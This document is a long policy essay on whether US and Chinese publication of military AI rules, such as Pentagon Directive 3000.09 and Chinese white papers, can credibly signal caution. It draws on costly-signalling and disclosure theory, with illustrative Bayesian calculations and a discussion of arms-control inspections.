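China's December 2021 paper was broader, covering military AI in general. It asked countries to act prudently, observe the law and keep humans responsible for weapons. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called it "gibberish" and pointed out that it placed no restriction on machines that choose their own targets. The criticism that the paper is vague is fair, but the article also claimed that neither country had rules restricting the development or use of these weapons, although the US had published Directive 3000.09 nine years earlier.

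The Chinese government published a white paper on arms control in November 2025. A white paper states the position of the whole government, so it has more political weight than a submission to one conference. The 2025 paper broadly repeats the earlier positions on military AI, including support for human control of weapons and opposition to seeking absolute military superiority. It contains no instructions for PLA officers on how to comply.

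### The 2026 summit

In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that 35 countries signed the final declaration. The United States and China declined to sign. Both had endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023, and the United States, but not China, had supported the Seoul summit's document in 2024.

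Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, gave reasons for both refusals. Jin thought Washington wanted to protect its lead and avoid demands for transparency. This is a Chinese newspaper's guess at American motives, and it is less convincing because the United States has published much more about its military rules than China has. Jin is probably more reliable on Beijing's thinking, and conceded that China needed room to develop its own military AI as it caught up.

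The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, repeated that weapons must always remain under human control. Li also said China would keep building an "intelligentized" military, meaning one rebuilt around AI, while avoiding an arms race and maintaining "policy transparency".

This last promise is useful to anyone who wants China to publish more, because it comes from Beijing's own account of the summit. But Li did not name any document that China would release. The ministry could argue that it has already kept the promise by publishing position papers, and Li had no authority to make the PLA publish anything.

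### What is missing from the PLA

Some Chinese texts discuss how the PLA should use AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for using it in command decisions, military simulations and equipment. Xi told the Party congress that autumn to speed up the development of "military intelligentization", and a 2019 defence white paper declared that "intelligentized" warfare was on the horizon. These documents set a direction for officers and companies, but none explains how an officer gets permission to field a weapon.

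In 2020 Kania knew of no PLA counterpart to Directive 3000.09 and no military AI strategy from the Central Military Commission. Little seems to have changed by June 2026, when Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, examined Chinese weapons development in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III*.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. China joined in 1983, so it has this duty. Its National Defense Law also affirms that China observes its treaties, but Mako found no detailed public procedure for the reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has published rules requiring legal review of its weapons. Article 36 does not require states to publish their procedures, so the lack of a public Chinese procedure would not breach it.

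In 2020, Kania found no public PLA policy or official statement describing how it tests these systems. Mako later found little public evidence that the makers of Chinese armed drones had designed them from the start with features such as automatic target discrimination or a way to abort an attack. The makers may have included such features without disclosing them, since arms manufacturers have good reason not to publicize how their weapons abort an attack.

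The third subject is who may authorise an attack. In March 2026 a Chinese state-owned company demonstrated Atlas, a system that lets one operator direct up to 96 drones. The company says the drones can tell targets apart, divide up the work and strike by themselves. No public PLA rule specifies whether the operator may release the swarm alone, or whether a senior officer must approve the attack or each target. Chinese law does require approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission to sell such a weapon abroad.

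American documents only partly explain who must approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 names the officials who approve such a weapon for service, but leaves its use in battle to commanders acting under the rules of engagement, most of which the Pentagon keeps secret. A Chinese officer facing an American drone swarm would therefore not know who had to approve its attack.

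The PLA almost certainly has internal rules on some of these subjects. In November 2020 China's defence ministry announced that the Central Military Commission had issued a new trial outline for joint operations, but did not release the text. The lack of a public document is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

### Civilian AI

The imbalance looks very different for civilian AI. China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2024, a government-backed standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in 2025. The framework is voluntary and covers dangers such as criminal misuse and loss of human control.

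China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies. They must use lawful training data and prevent banned content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Another set of rules has required labels on AI-generated material since September 2025.

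Under a published technical standard, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and a model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Much of this testing concerns politics, discrimination and other forbidden content, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that the PLA or a laboratory uses only internally.

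The United States has no comparable national law for AI companies. Its main civilian policy documents are executive orders, voluntary standards and plans, such as the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. An executive order binds government agencies more directly than companies, and a new president can cancel it on their first day, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order. Some states have gone further, including California, which passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

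The US government has recently become more secretive about AI testing. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. The order is public, but in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose information about the framework itself.

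There are legitimate reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. These reasons apply less to the general procedure, such as which agency runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. The refusal also makes it awkward for Bessent to compare testing methods with China. American officials may be willing to tell Chinese counterparts in private what they will not tell the American public, but that would be hard to defend in Congress.

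### Where publication is one-sided

In this table, "partly published" means a public text covers only some of the subject. "Not found" means no public text is known. The government may have kept its text secret or never written one.

| Kind of document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for approving autonomous weapons | Published | Not found |
| Procedure for legal review of new weapons | Published | Not found |
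| Rules for testing military AI | Partly published | Not found |
| Rules on who may authorise an attack | Partly published | Not found |
| Approvals and refusals of particular autonomous weapons | Not found | Not found |
| AI ethics principles that bind the military | Published | Not found |
| Military AI strategy | Published | Partly published |
| Position papers and declarations for other states | Published | Published |
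| National plan for civilian AI | Published | Published |
| Voluntary safety framework for civilian AI | Published | Published |
| Binding rules for AI companies | Partly published (state laws, no general federal law) | Published |
| Tests for civilian models before release | Partly published | Published, mainly for content |

Of the two countries, only the United States publishes binding rules on how its military approves, reviews and tests weapons that use AI. For civilian AI, China publishes more about what companies must do and how they must test their models. Differences in openness don't fully explain either gap. The United States has no general AI law to publish, whereas China's military must have some way of approving its weapons, even though it has not published binding rules.

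The gap between what the two countries publish on military AI could narrow if the United States published less or China published more. If the Pentagon withholds the new version of Directive 3000.09, or moves its main requirements into a classified text, the United States will lose its best example of openness. The Senate's bill would make that harder by writing the review into public law. If China published even a two-page summary of how the PLA reviews a new weapon, it would fill a line of the table that has been empty since the dialogues began and give some substance to Li's promise in A Coruña.

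## What a published policy tells a rival

A Chinese officer who reads Directive 3000.09 cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon would hold back an unreliable weapon that it badly wanted to use. A careless military that wanted to look careful could publish the same rules on human judgment that a careful one would. How much the officer should conclude from the rules depends on how much more a careless military would give up by publishing them than a careful one would.

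### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguishes signals from indices. A signal has an agreed meaning, like a word, so a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe is hard to fake because it reflects a government's real abilities or intentions. An American diplomat's statement that drones break off an attack when they lose contact with their operator is a signal. If Chinese radar crews repeatedly see American drones do this in exercises, they have something closer to an index, although the Pentagon could stage the exercises for them to see.

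Later writers use "signal" for any statement or act meant to convey information, and ask what the sender gives up or risks by sending it. In 1997 James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs by spending something it can't get back, or tie its hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt it. A public threat ties a leader's hands if voters would punish the leader for not carrying it out.

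Fearon was mainly interested in threats. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applied the same reasoning to reassurance. To reassure a rival, a peaceful government has to do something that a hostile one would hesitate to copy, such as giving up weapons it would need for an attack. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to hurt a hostile government that sends it, but need not hurt a peaceful one.

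Fearon's two costs differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether the sender's later conduct changes them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) combines these differences to get four kinds of cost. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table pairs an example from military crises with one from their report.

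| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Crisis example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Building facilities to test AI |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking a promise or threat | A public threat to fight | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining the base | Continued verification of AI systems |
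| Reducible | Now, but the sender recovers some of it by acting as promised | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET also counts a government's unilateral statements of AI policy as a way of tying its hands. But a statement constrains a government only if somebody would punish it for breaking its word. The report recommended testing signals in exercises and in dialogues with competitors. The Track 2 game in Thailand, whose scenario had one country's faulty weapon kill the other's pilot, served roughly this purpose.

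Cheap talk can still carry some information. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites Anne Sartori's argument that governments have a reason to be honest because they want to be believed next time. A government also has little reason to lie when both sides gain from the truth, such as when it discloses the route of an unarmed drone that might otherwise collide with a fighter.

Another advantage of Directive 3000.09 is that the Pentagon wrote it for its own staff. If it named the wrong officials, American programme managers would send their paperwork to the wrong offices. A Chinese reader can therefore trust its account of the procedure more than a diplomat's speech, unless the Pentagon has also issued a secret order that overrides it. The directive is much weaker evidence of how strictly the named officials judge the weapons.

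### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising an estimate in light of new evidence. In the formal models that Little (2023) surveys, a rational reader knows what each kind of speaker is likely to say and uses the rule to work out which kind is speaking.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is cautious, meaning that it tests autonomous weapons thoroughly even when this slows it down. Suppose also that a cautious state has an 80% chance of publishing a policy on human control, and an incautious state has a 60% chance. The figures in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

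Imagine 200 such rivals, half of them cautious. Eighty of the cautious states publish a policy, and so do 60 of the incautious ones. Of the 140 that publish, 80 are cautious, or 57%. In symbols:

P(cautious | published) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

The policy has raised the estimated probability that the rival is cautious by only seven percentage points, because incautious states publish almost as often as cautious ones. The probability of publishing is 0.8 for a cautious state and 0.6 for an incautious one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

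If the policy also lets outsiders review the state's weapons, only 60 of the 100 cautious states adopt it, because the others do not want foreigners to see their drones. Incautious states have more to hide, and only 15 of them adopt it. The likelihood ratio is now 4, and because 60 of the 75 states with the stronger policy are cautious, the estimate rises from 50% to 80%.

The result also depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

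| Estimate before reading | After a plain policy | After a policy with outside review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% |
| 50% | 57% | 80% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% |

A very suspicious reader can follow the rule perfectly, accept that outside review is strong evidence, and still think the rival is probably careless.

### What makes a policy document costly

Directive 3000.09 falls between the two policies in the example. It requires tests and two rounds of senior approval, which would burden a careless military more than a careful one. But the reviewers work for the same department as the people who want the weapon, and no outsider checks their decisions.

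The waiver weakens the signal further. A careless state has less reason to refuse outside review if it can accept it in peacetime and quietly skip it in an emergency. Suppose the number of careless states adopting the policy rises from 15 to 40, while 60 cautious states still adopt it. The reader's estimate of the chance that an adopting state is cautious then falls from 80% to 60%. The Pentagon could recover some of that credibility by publishing how often it had used the waiver, even without naming the weapons.

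Legal force can also make a published policy harder to abandon, depending on who can change the rule. The deputy secretary of defense can revise the directive without asking Congress. If the Senate's draft defence bill became law, the Pentagon would need a new act of Congress to abolish the review. A Chinese reader could then expect a public argument before the rule was repealed, though officials might waive it without one.

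Spending money persuades a rival that a military is cautious only if a careless military would rather spend it on something else. Any military wants weapons that hit their targets, so a new firing range is weak evidence of caution. Paying engineers for years to look for ways a drone might mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher is stronger evidence. This would be an installment cost, and Quek notes that a sender who has promised to keep paying may later stop, as could happen in any year if Congress cut the testing budget.

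Reports to a legislature reach people who may want to embarrass the government. The most detailed proposals are in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could show that it would not abuse very powerful AI. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through Special Access Programs. The defense secretary can waive the normal reporting on some of them, so that only the leaders of the relevant congressional committees and a few of their staff receive certain information. Patell and Guest suggest barring such waivers for weapons derived from AI. China would not see the reports, but it would know that more members of Congress, including the president's opponents, had seen them.

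Embarrassment may be the weakest of these penalties for reversing a policy. Yoder reports experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. Voters who distrust China may be glad when a president drops a promise that restrained American forces. But the evidence is mixed. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that the fear of punishment can make assurances credible. Allies could also object, but Yoder thinks this matters only if they dislike the reversal and have a realistic alternative to American protection.

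### A change of administration

Patell and Guest call another difficulty the "type shift" problem. In standard models of signalling, a state is either cautious or not and stays that way, but a real government's caution can change when it gets new leaders or its current ones change their minds.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the present American government is cautious, and thinks that a cautious government has a 70% chance of a cautious successor and an incautious one a 30% chance. The reader's estimate that the next government will be cautious is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. A reader who saw only the plain policy, and is 57% sure that the present government is cautious, would estimate 53% for the next one. For both readers, one election removes more than half of what they had learned.

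Directive 3000.09 has been more stable than this suggests. It stayed in force through three changes of president after 2012, and the 2023 revision changed little of substance. A Chinese analyst could reasonably have treated it as the settled view of the American military rather than of one president. The October 2024 framework, by contrast, lasted less than two years.

The analyst would also notice what the new government was doing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the department as "moving aggressively" to field AI. This would make a suspicious reader less willing to assume that the officials who approve weapons are as demanding as before. It does not prove that the department has become careless, since a military can buy quickly and still test well.

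Patell and Guest warned in February 2026, before Trump ordered the directive rewritten, that a rival could misread even a well-meant update. Chinese officers might conclude that the Pentagon had changed its rules because it had discovered a new AI capability, and speed up their own programmes to match it. Publishing the reasons for each change with the new text could reduce this risk.

### The problem of demonstrating restraint

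*Demonstrating Restraint* is mainly about a more extreme case than the approval of drones. If the United States seemed close to building AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, a rival might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask whether Washington could convince the rival that it would not use such power to threaten the rival's survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily bring this kind of dominance, but fear of it alone might lead a government to start a war.

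Their model is a game with three moves. The American government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The government first decides whether to promise restraint. The rival then chooses whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States acquires the powerful AI and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose the American government promises not to use AI to dominate its rival. On an arbitrary scale, an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating the rival and lose 5 in reputation by breaking the promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break its word for a net gain of 45. A restrained government would make the same promise and keep it, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of government it faces.

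Spending money in advance does not help either. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also be buying the chance to gain 50. The aggressive government would therefore pay any sum the restrained government would.

If the penalty for breaking the promise were 60 instead of 5, even the aggressive government would do better to keep its word. The rival still could not tell which kind of government it faced, but it would be safe with either. A rule can therefore reassure a rival without revealing anything about the rule-maker's character, if the penalty for breaking it is large enough.

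Finding a penalty that large is difficult. Patell and Guest consider keeping American AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise, but they think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such schemes today. Their more modest suggestions include giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. They think regular diplomacy, including Track 2 talks, can renew reassurances as governments change but cannot provide the penalty.

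The problem is easier for ordinary military AI. A government that secretly skips some tests gains a few months rather than dominance over China, so a smaller penalty might deter it. But the penalty works only if the rival can detect the skipped tests, which are much harder to see than an attack.

### What leaders and analysts look at

All these calculations assume that the reader pays attention to the document. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) suggests that many leaders would not. Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out what governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions.

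The study compared three explanations. Observers might look at costly behaviour, such as signing an arms control treaty or withdrawing from a foreign war. They might look at the growth or decline of the adversary's forces. Or their attention might be selective, with leaders relying on vivid personal impressions and their own theories, and intelligence agencies on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. Yarhi-Milo tested these explanations against the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union and British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

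In each case, she checked whether opinions changed when the adversary's forces or behaviour did, and what reasons the leaders and analysts gave. Selective attention explained the results best. Face-to-face meetings made a strong impression on leaders, but she expected leaders to be reluctant to rely on dry evidence about an adversary, such as "the contents of its doctrinal manuals", even when it was extremely reliable.

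If Chinese leaders behave similarly, Xi would learn more about American intentions from an hour with Trump in Shenzhen than from the 24-page directive. The directive's readers would be PLA analysts, lawyers and the experts who attend Track 2 meetings. Those experts could make the directive more vivid, for example by telling an official how a retired American general had explained it over dinner.

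However, all three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because she could not get comparable records from the other side. She also studied which evidence people used, not whether they reached the right conclusion, so a leader who trusts a personal impression over a reliable document may be making a mistake.

### Experiments on costly signals

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. The participants read about an invented country, X, that threatened war over a piece of territory. They learned how much the threat had cost X, or would cost it later (nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale), and rated how likely X was to carry it out. A cost of 10 of any kind made the threat more believable. A cost of 2 did so only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. If people judge policies the same way, a directive that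 is only slightly inconvenient for the Pentagon may persuade them no more than a speech.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports an experiment in which two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands, affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve. Both also affected the public's judgments.

These two studies concerned toughness, which is probably easier to demonstrate than goodwill. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied reassurance with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. Costly signals drove opinions further apart, which the researchers attributed to people's tendency to dismiss information that conflicts with their beliefs.

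Two readers can both reason correctly and still end up further apart, so a widening gap does not by itself prove bias. In the Bayesian table above, the readers who start at 10% and 50% move to 31% and 80% after the policy with outside review, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 49. The suspicious reader in the table still responds to the evidence. A reader who dismisses the review as a trick stays at 10%, and a stronger policy from the same government may not help.

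Hostile acts seem easier to believe than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that mobilising a small part of an army convinced people that a country was hostile, while withdrawing even a large part did not convince them that it wanted better relations. A Chinese reader with the same bias might give more weight to Hegseth's call for an "AI-first" force than to a decade of published rules on human judgment. None of these experiments tested Chinese officials, so this is a guess about how they would react.

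### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

Some scholars think it is nearly impossible to work out a rival's intentions. Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argued that neither a country's political system nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. A 2015 policy brief from International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, applied this argument to the two countries.

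Sebastian Rosato argues that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. A peaceful government may hide its intentions to deter attackers, and an aggressive one may do so to surprise its victims. Buying defensive weapons proves little, because governments have been unable to agree on which weapons are defensive, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 showed. And even if Beijing knew the present American government's intentions, it could not know the next one's.

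Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to cases that other scholars regard as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. Rosato concludes that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and so competed for security.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). The best answer to Rosato is that governments seldom need to be confident of a rival's intentions, only to estimate them well enough to choose between particular actions. Suppose China would rush an untested weapon into service if it thought the chance that the Pentagon was careless was above 30%, and its estimate starts at 50%. An American policy without outside review lowers the estimate to 43%, which doesn't change China's decision, but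 a policy with outside review lowers it to 20%, and China keeps testing. Patell and Guest similarly argue that modest reassurance may be enough to stop a frightened rival from attacking.

Yoder takes a position between Rosato and the optimists, arguing that reassurance is possible but harder than showing resolve, especially for a rising power. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. Americans could not tell whether China was content with these institutions or waiting to challenge them until it was stronger, because a China with hostile plans would also have cooperated.

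Rosato's objections are also weaker against a directive on weapons than against a promise of peace. They concern whether a state plans to use force, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers how the Pentagon approves and tests certain weapons. A Chinese officer may be convinced that the United States would fight over Taiwan and still want to know whether an American drone that loses contact with its operator will attack or turn back. The directive requires designers to plan for such failures, and the officer can compare that requirement with what American drones do.

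## What a rival can infer from silence

The PLA has not published a rule for what its drones do when they lose contact with their operators. An American officer can't tell whether it has no rule, a poor one, or a good one that it keeps secret like its other rules. Economists have a well-known argument for assuming the worst.

### Why a seller's silence is bad news

Suppose five people are selling used cars, and each has an inspector's certificate giving the car a different grade from 1 to 5. If they all hide their certificates, buyers assume an average grade of 3, so the owner of the best car shows the certificate. The other four cars now average 2.5, so the owners of the cars with grades 3 and 4 show theirs too. The last two cars average 1.5, so the owner of the car with grade 2 also shows the certificate. Only the owner of the worst car stays silent, and buyers can infer that its grade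 is 1.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them. He can be vague, but a buyer who hears that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it barely exceeds it, if at all. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

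If armies behaved like this salesman, the most cautious would publish their rules to stand out, slightly less cautious ones would follow, and only the most careless would stay silent. The argument has four premises:

- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The reader can check what the other side discloses, including whether it is complete.
- The reader knows that the information exists.
- The reader is suspicious of silence.

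### How the premises fail for military AI

A car seller loses nothing by showing a certificate, but a military can help an enemy by publishing a rule. If the PLA published a rule that drones return to base when they lose contact with their operators, an enemy would know that jamming the radio link sends them home. A rule naming the officers who must approve a new weapon would reveal no such weakness. The risk of helping an enemy can therefore explain why the PLA keeps some of its rules secret, but not why it keeps nearly all of them secret.

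Milgrom suggested that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws could keep the salesman honest. No court punishes a government for misdescribing its weapons policy, and a foreign reader can rarely watch the policy at work. A cautious PLA might therefore see little point in publishing rules that it expects Americans to disbelieve. The buyer in Milgrom's model can also confirm that the salesman has left nothing out, but a Chinese reader of American policy cannot, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI provides for a classified annex that might change what the public text means.

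The third premise, which lecture slides from Duke University (2025) state for companies, is that the manager always has information and the market knows it. This premise may be the weakest. The PLA may have no settled policy on some uses of AI, and its officers may still be arguing about the rules for newer weapons, such as drone swarms. The State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its white paper of November 2025, that China "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism" for military AI. This could mean that the PLA still lacks such a system, that it has begun to build one, or that every country needs one.

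Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management show that silence is weaker evidence against a seller when some sellers have nothing to disclose. The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are cautious, and that 40 states, 20 of them cautious, have not yet settled on a policy. Of the 60 that have one, the 30 cautious states publish and the 30 careless ones do not. That leaves 70 silent states, of which 20, or 29%, are cautious. If every state had a policy, none of the silent states would be cautious.

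Military rules also differ from a salesman's facts because armies do not always want to look cautious, whereas a salesman on commission always wants the buyer to think better of the product. An army that announced that a human must approve every shot might encourage an enemy to strike before approval was given, so it may prefer to keep even a very careful rule secret.

Even in ordinary markets, those with the best news sometimes stay silent. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them. A famous school can leave its ranking out of a brochure because applicants already think well of it. A good reputation is a poor explanation for the PLA's silence, since few Americans assume its testing is excellent.

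### An experiment on silence

The fourth premise concerns the reader, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game in which a sender knew something that a receiver did not, and chose whether to disclose it. The receiver then had to act, with or without the information. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers what they believed.

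Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Those who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the used-car example, a buyer who sees no certificate would guess that the car is a 2 or a 3, so the owner of the worst car benefits from keeping quiet.

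The players had no reason to dislike each other, whereas many American officials already distrust the PLA and may well make the opposite mistake. But the finding about feedback probably applies to these officials too. A player who guesses wrong can learn the answer and do better in the next round, while an intelligence analyst may wait decades to find out what, if anything, a foreign army was hiding.

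### Silence from an open state and from a secretive one

Silence is weaker evidence that a government is incautious if cautious governments often stay silent too. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, cautious states published a policy on human control 80% of the time and incautious states 60% of the time. Of 100 states of each kind, then, 20 cautious and 40 incautious ones publish nothing. A reader who initially thought a state was 50% likely to be cautious should lower that estimate to 20 out of 60, or 33%, if the state publishes nothing.

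Now suppose the state belongs to a group that keeps almost everything about its armed forces secret. Perhaps 90 of 100 cautious states in this group publish nothing, as do 95 of 100 incautious ones. The estimated chance that a silent state is cautious is then 90 out of 185, or 49%, so the reader learns almost nothing from its silence.

| Habit of the state | Cautious states that stay silent | Incautious states that stay silent | Estimate after silence | Estimate after publication |
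|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually publishes | 20 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 33% | 57% |
| Usually keeps secrets | 90 in 100 | 95 in 100 | 49% | 67% |

An American who expects the PLA to publish as readily as the Pentagon would mistake the PLA's general habit of secrecy for a sign of carelessness with AI. They would put the chance that it is careful at 33%, when the evidence supports 49%.

With these figures, a policy from the secretive state is better evidence of caution than one from the open state. Ten cautious and five incautious secretive states publish, so the estimated chance that a state that publishes is cautious rises to 67%, compared with 57% for the open state. By the same reasoning, American silence is more informative than Chinese silence. The Pentagon has published Directive 3000.09 since 2012. If it withholds the new version, a Chinese analyst would have more reason to suspect a change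 for the worse than an American analyst has when the PLA publishes nothing. So far, though, the new version may just be late.

The PLA's record on other weapons is a better guide to what it would publish about its AI than the practice of China's internet regulator. The PLA's silence on AI might look selective because China publishes detailed AI rules for companies, but the PLA was secretive about its nuclear forces long before anyone asked about its AI.

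### Why Beijing publishes so little

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers defence and the activities of the armed forces. Officers risk punishment for releasing a document without permission, but probably not for withholding a harmless one. The law explains individual officers' caution better than the leadership's, because the Central Military Commission could clear some of its policies for release. The Pentagon does this, even though the United States also punishes people who leak military secrets.

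A second reason is weakness. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua, traces China's secrecy to its position as the weaker nuclear power. China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to draw it into a treaty limiting nuclear tests before it had a bomb. By the time China signed a full test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Wu argues that this history taught Beijing to see arms control as a tool stronger states use to hold it back, and to put building up its forces ahead of reassuring other states.

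Secrecy helps protect a state with few missiles, because an enemy that knows where they are may be able to destroy them all. The PLA would have a similar reason to keep quiet about its AI systems if it thinks they are less reliable than American ones, because a full account of how it tests them might show where they fail. Silence is therefore a possible sign of weak systems, but not necessarily of careless testing, since an army can test its drones thoroughly and still get embarrassing results.

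The argument also becomes less convincing as China gets stronger. Wu puts China's nuclear stockpile at around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and thinks Beijing should now pay more attention to reducing risks. But Wu says China's nuclear planners still worry about whether their forces could survive an American first strike.

Beijing justifies its secrecy on the grounds that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office argued that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and gave China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, reads this as a rejection of demands to reveal more about what is in China's arsenal and where. Rust also doubts that a sudden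 end to China's long habit of secrecy would be good news, because it might mean that China was moving away from its defensive nuclear posture too.

The white paper makes this argument only about nuclear weapons, but if Beijing applied it to AI, the argument would be a reason to publish more. A rule on who must approve an autonomous weapon is a policy, and publishing it would reveal no numbers, locations or computer code. Chinese officials might reply that the white paper already states the policy by calling for all relevant weapons to be under human control. A foreign officer can learn from that what China intends, but not how a PLA unit is supposed to achieve it.

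China does share information when it chooses to. For example, it told other countries in advance about its September 2024 test launch of an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes this approach as selective transparency on China's own terms.

### Assurance and exposure

Wu's account emphasises China's history, but stronger and more open states have also hidden their weaknesses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain such secrecy more generally, arguing that inspections that reassure a rival also give it information it could use in a war.

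In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another wants to make sure that it does not. An agreement requires inspections thorough enough to make cheating not worthwhile. The inspections must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or win an arms race. If deterring cheating requires catching at least 70% of violations, but any inspections that would catch more than 50% would reveal too much, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

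Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. The head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could count without permission.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators initially considered letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Both sides feared this would expose their other secrets, so they settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

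Military AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Military software is small, easy to change and hard to tell apart from civilian programs, so inspectors would need to examine it closely. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a closed state more, because it has more secrets left to reveal than a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories. China accepts inspections more readily where they expose less. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites.

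Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest ways to reduce the problem, such as limits on features that outsiders can see, including a drone's size, weight and payload. A rival can check a drone's weight without seeing any code, just as it could check a battleship's guns, but the weight reveals little about when the drone will fire.

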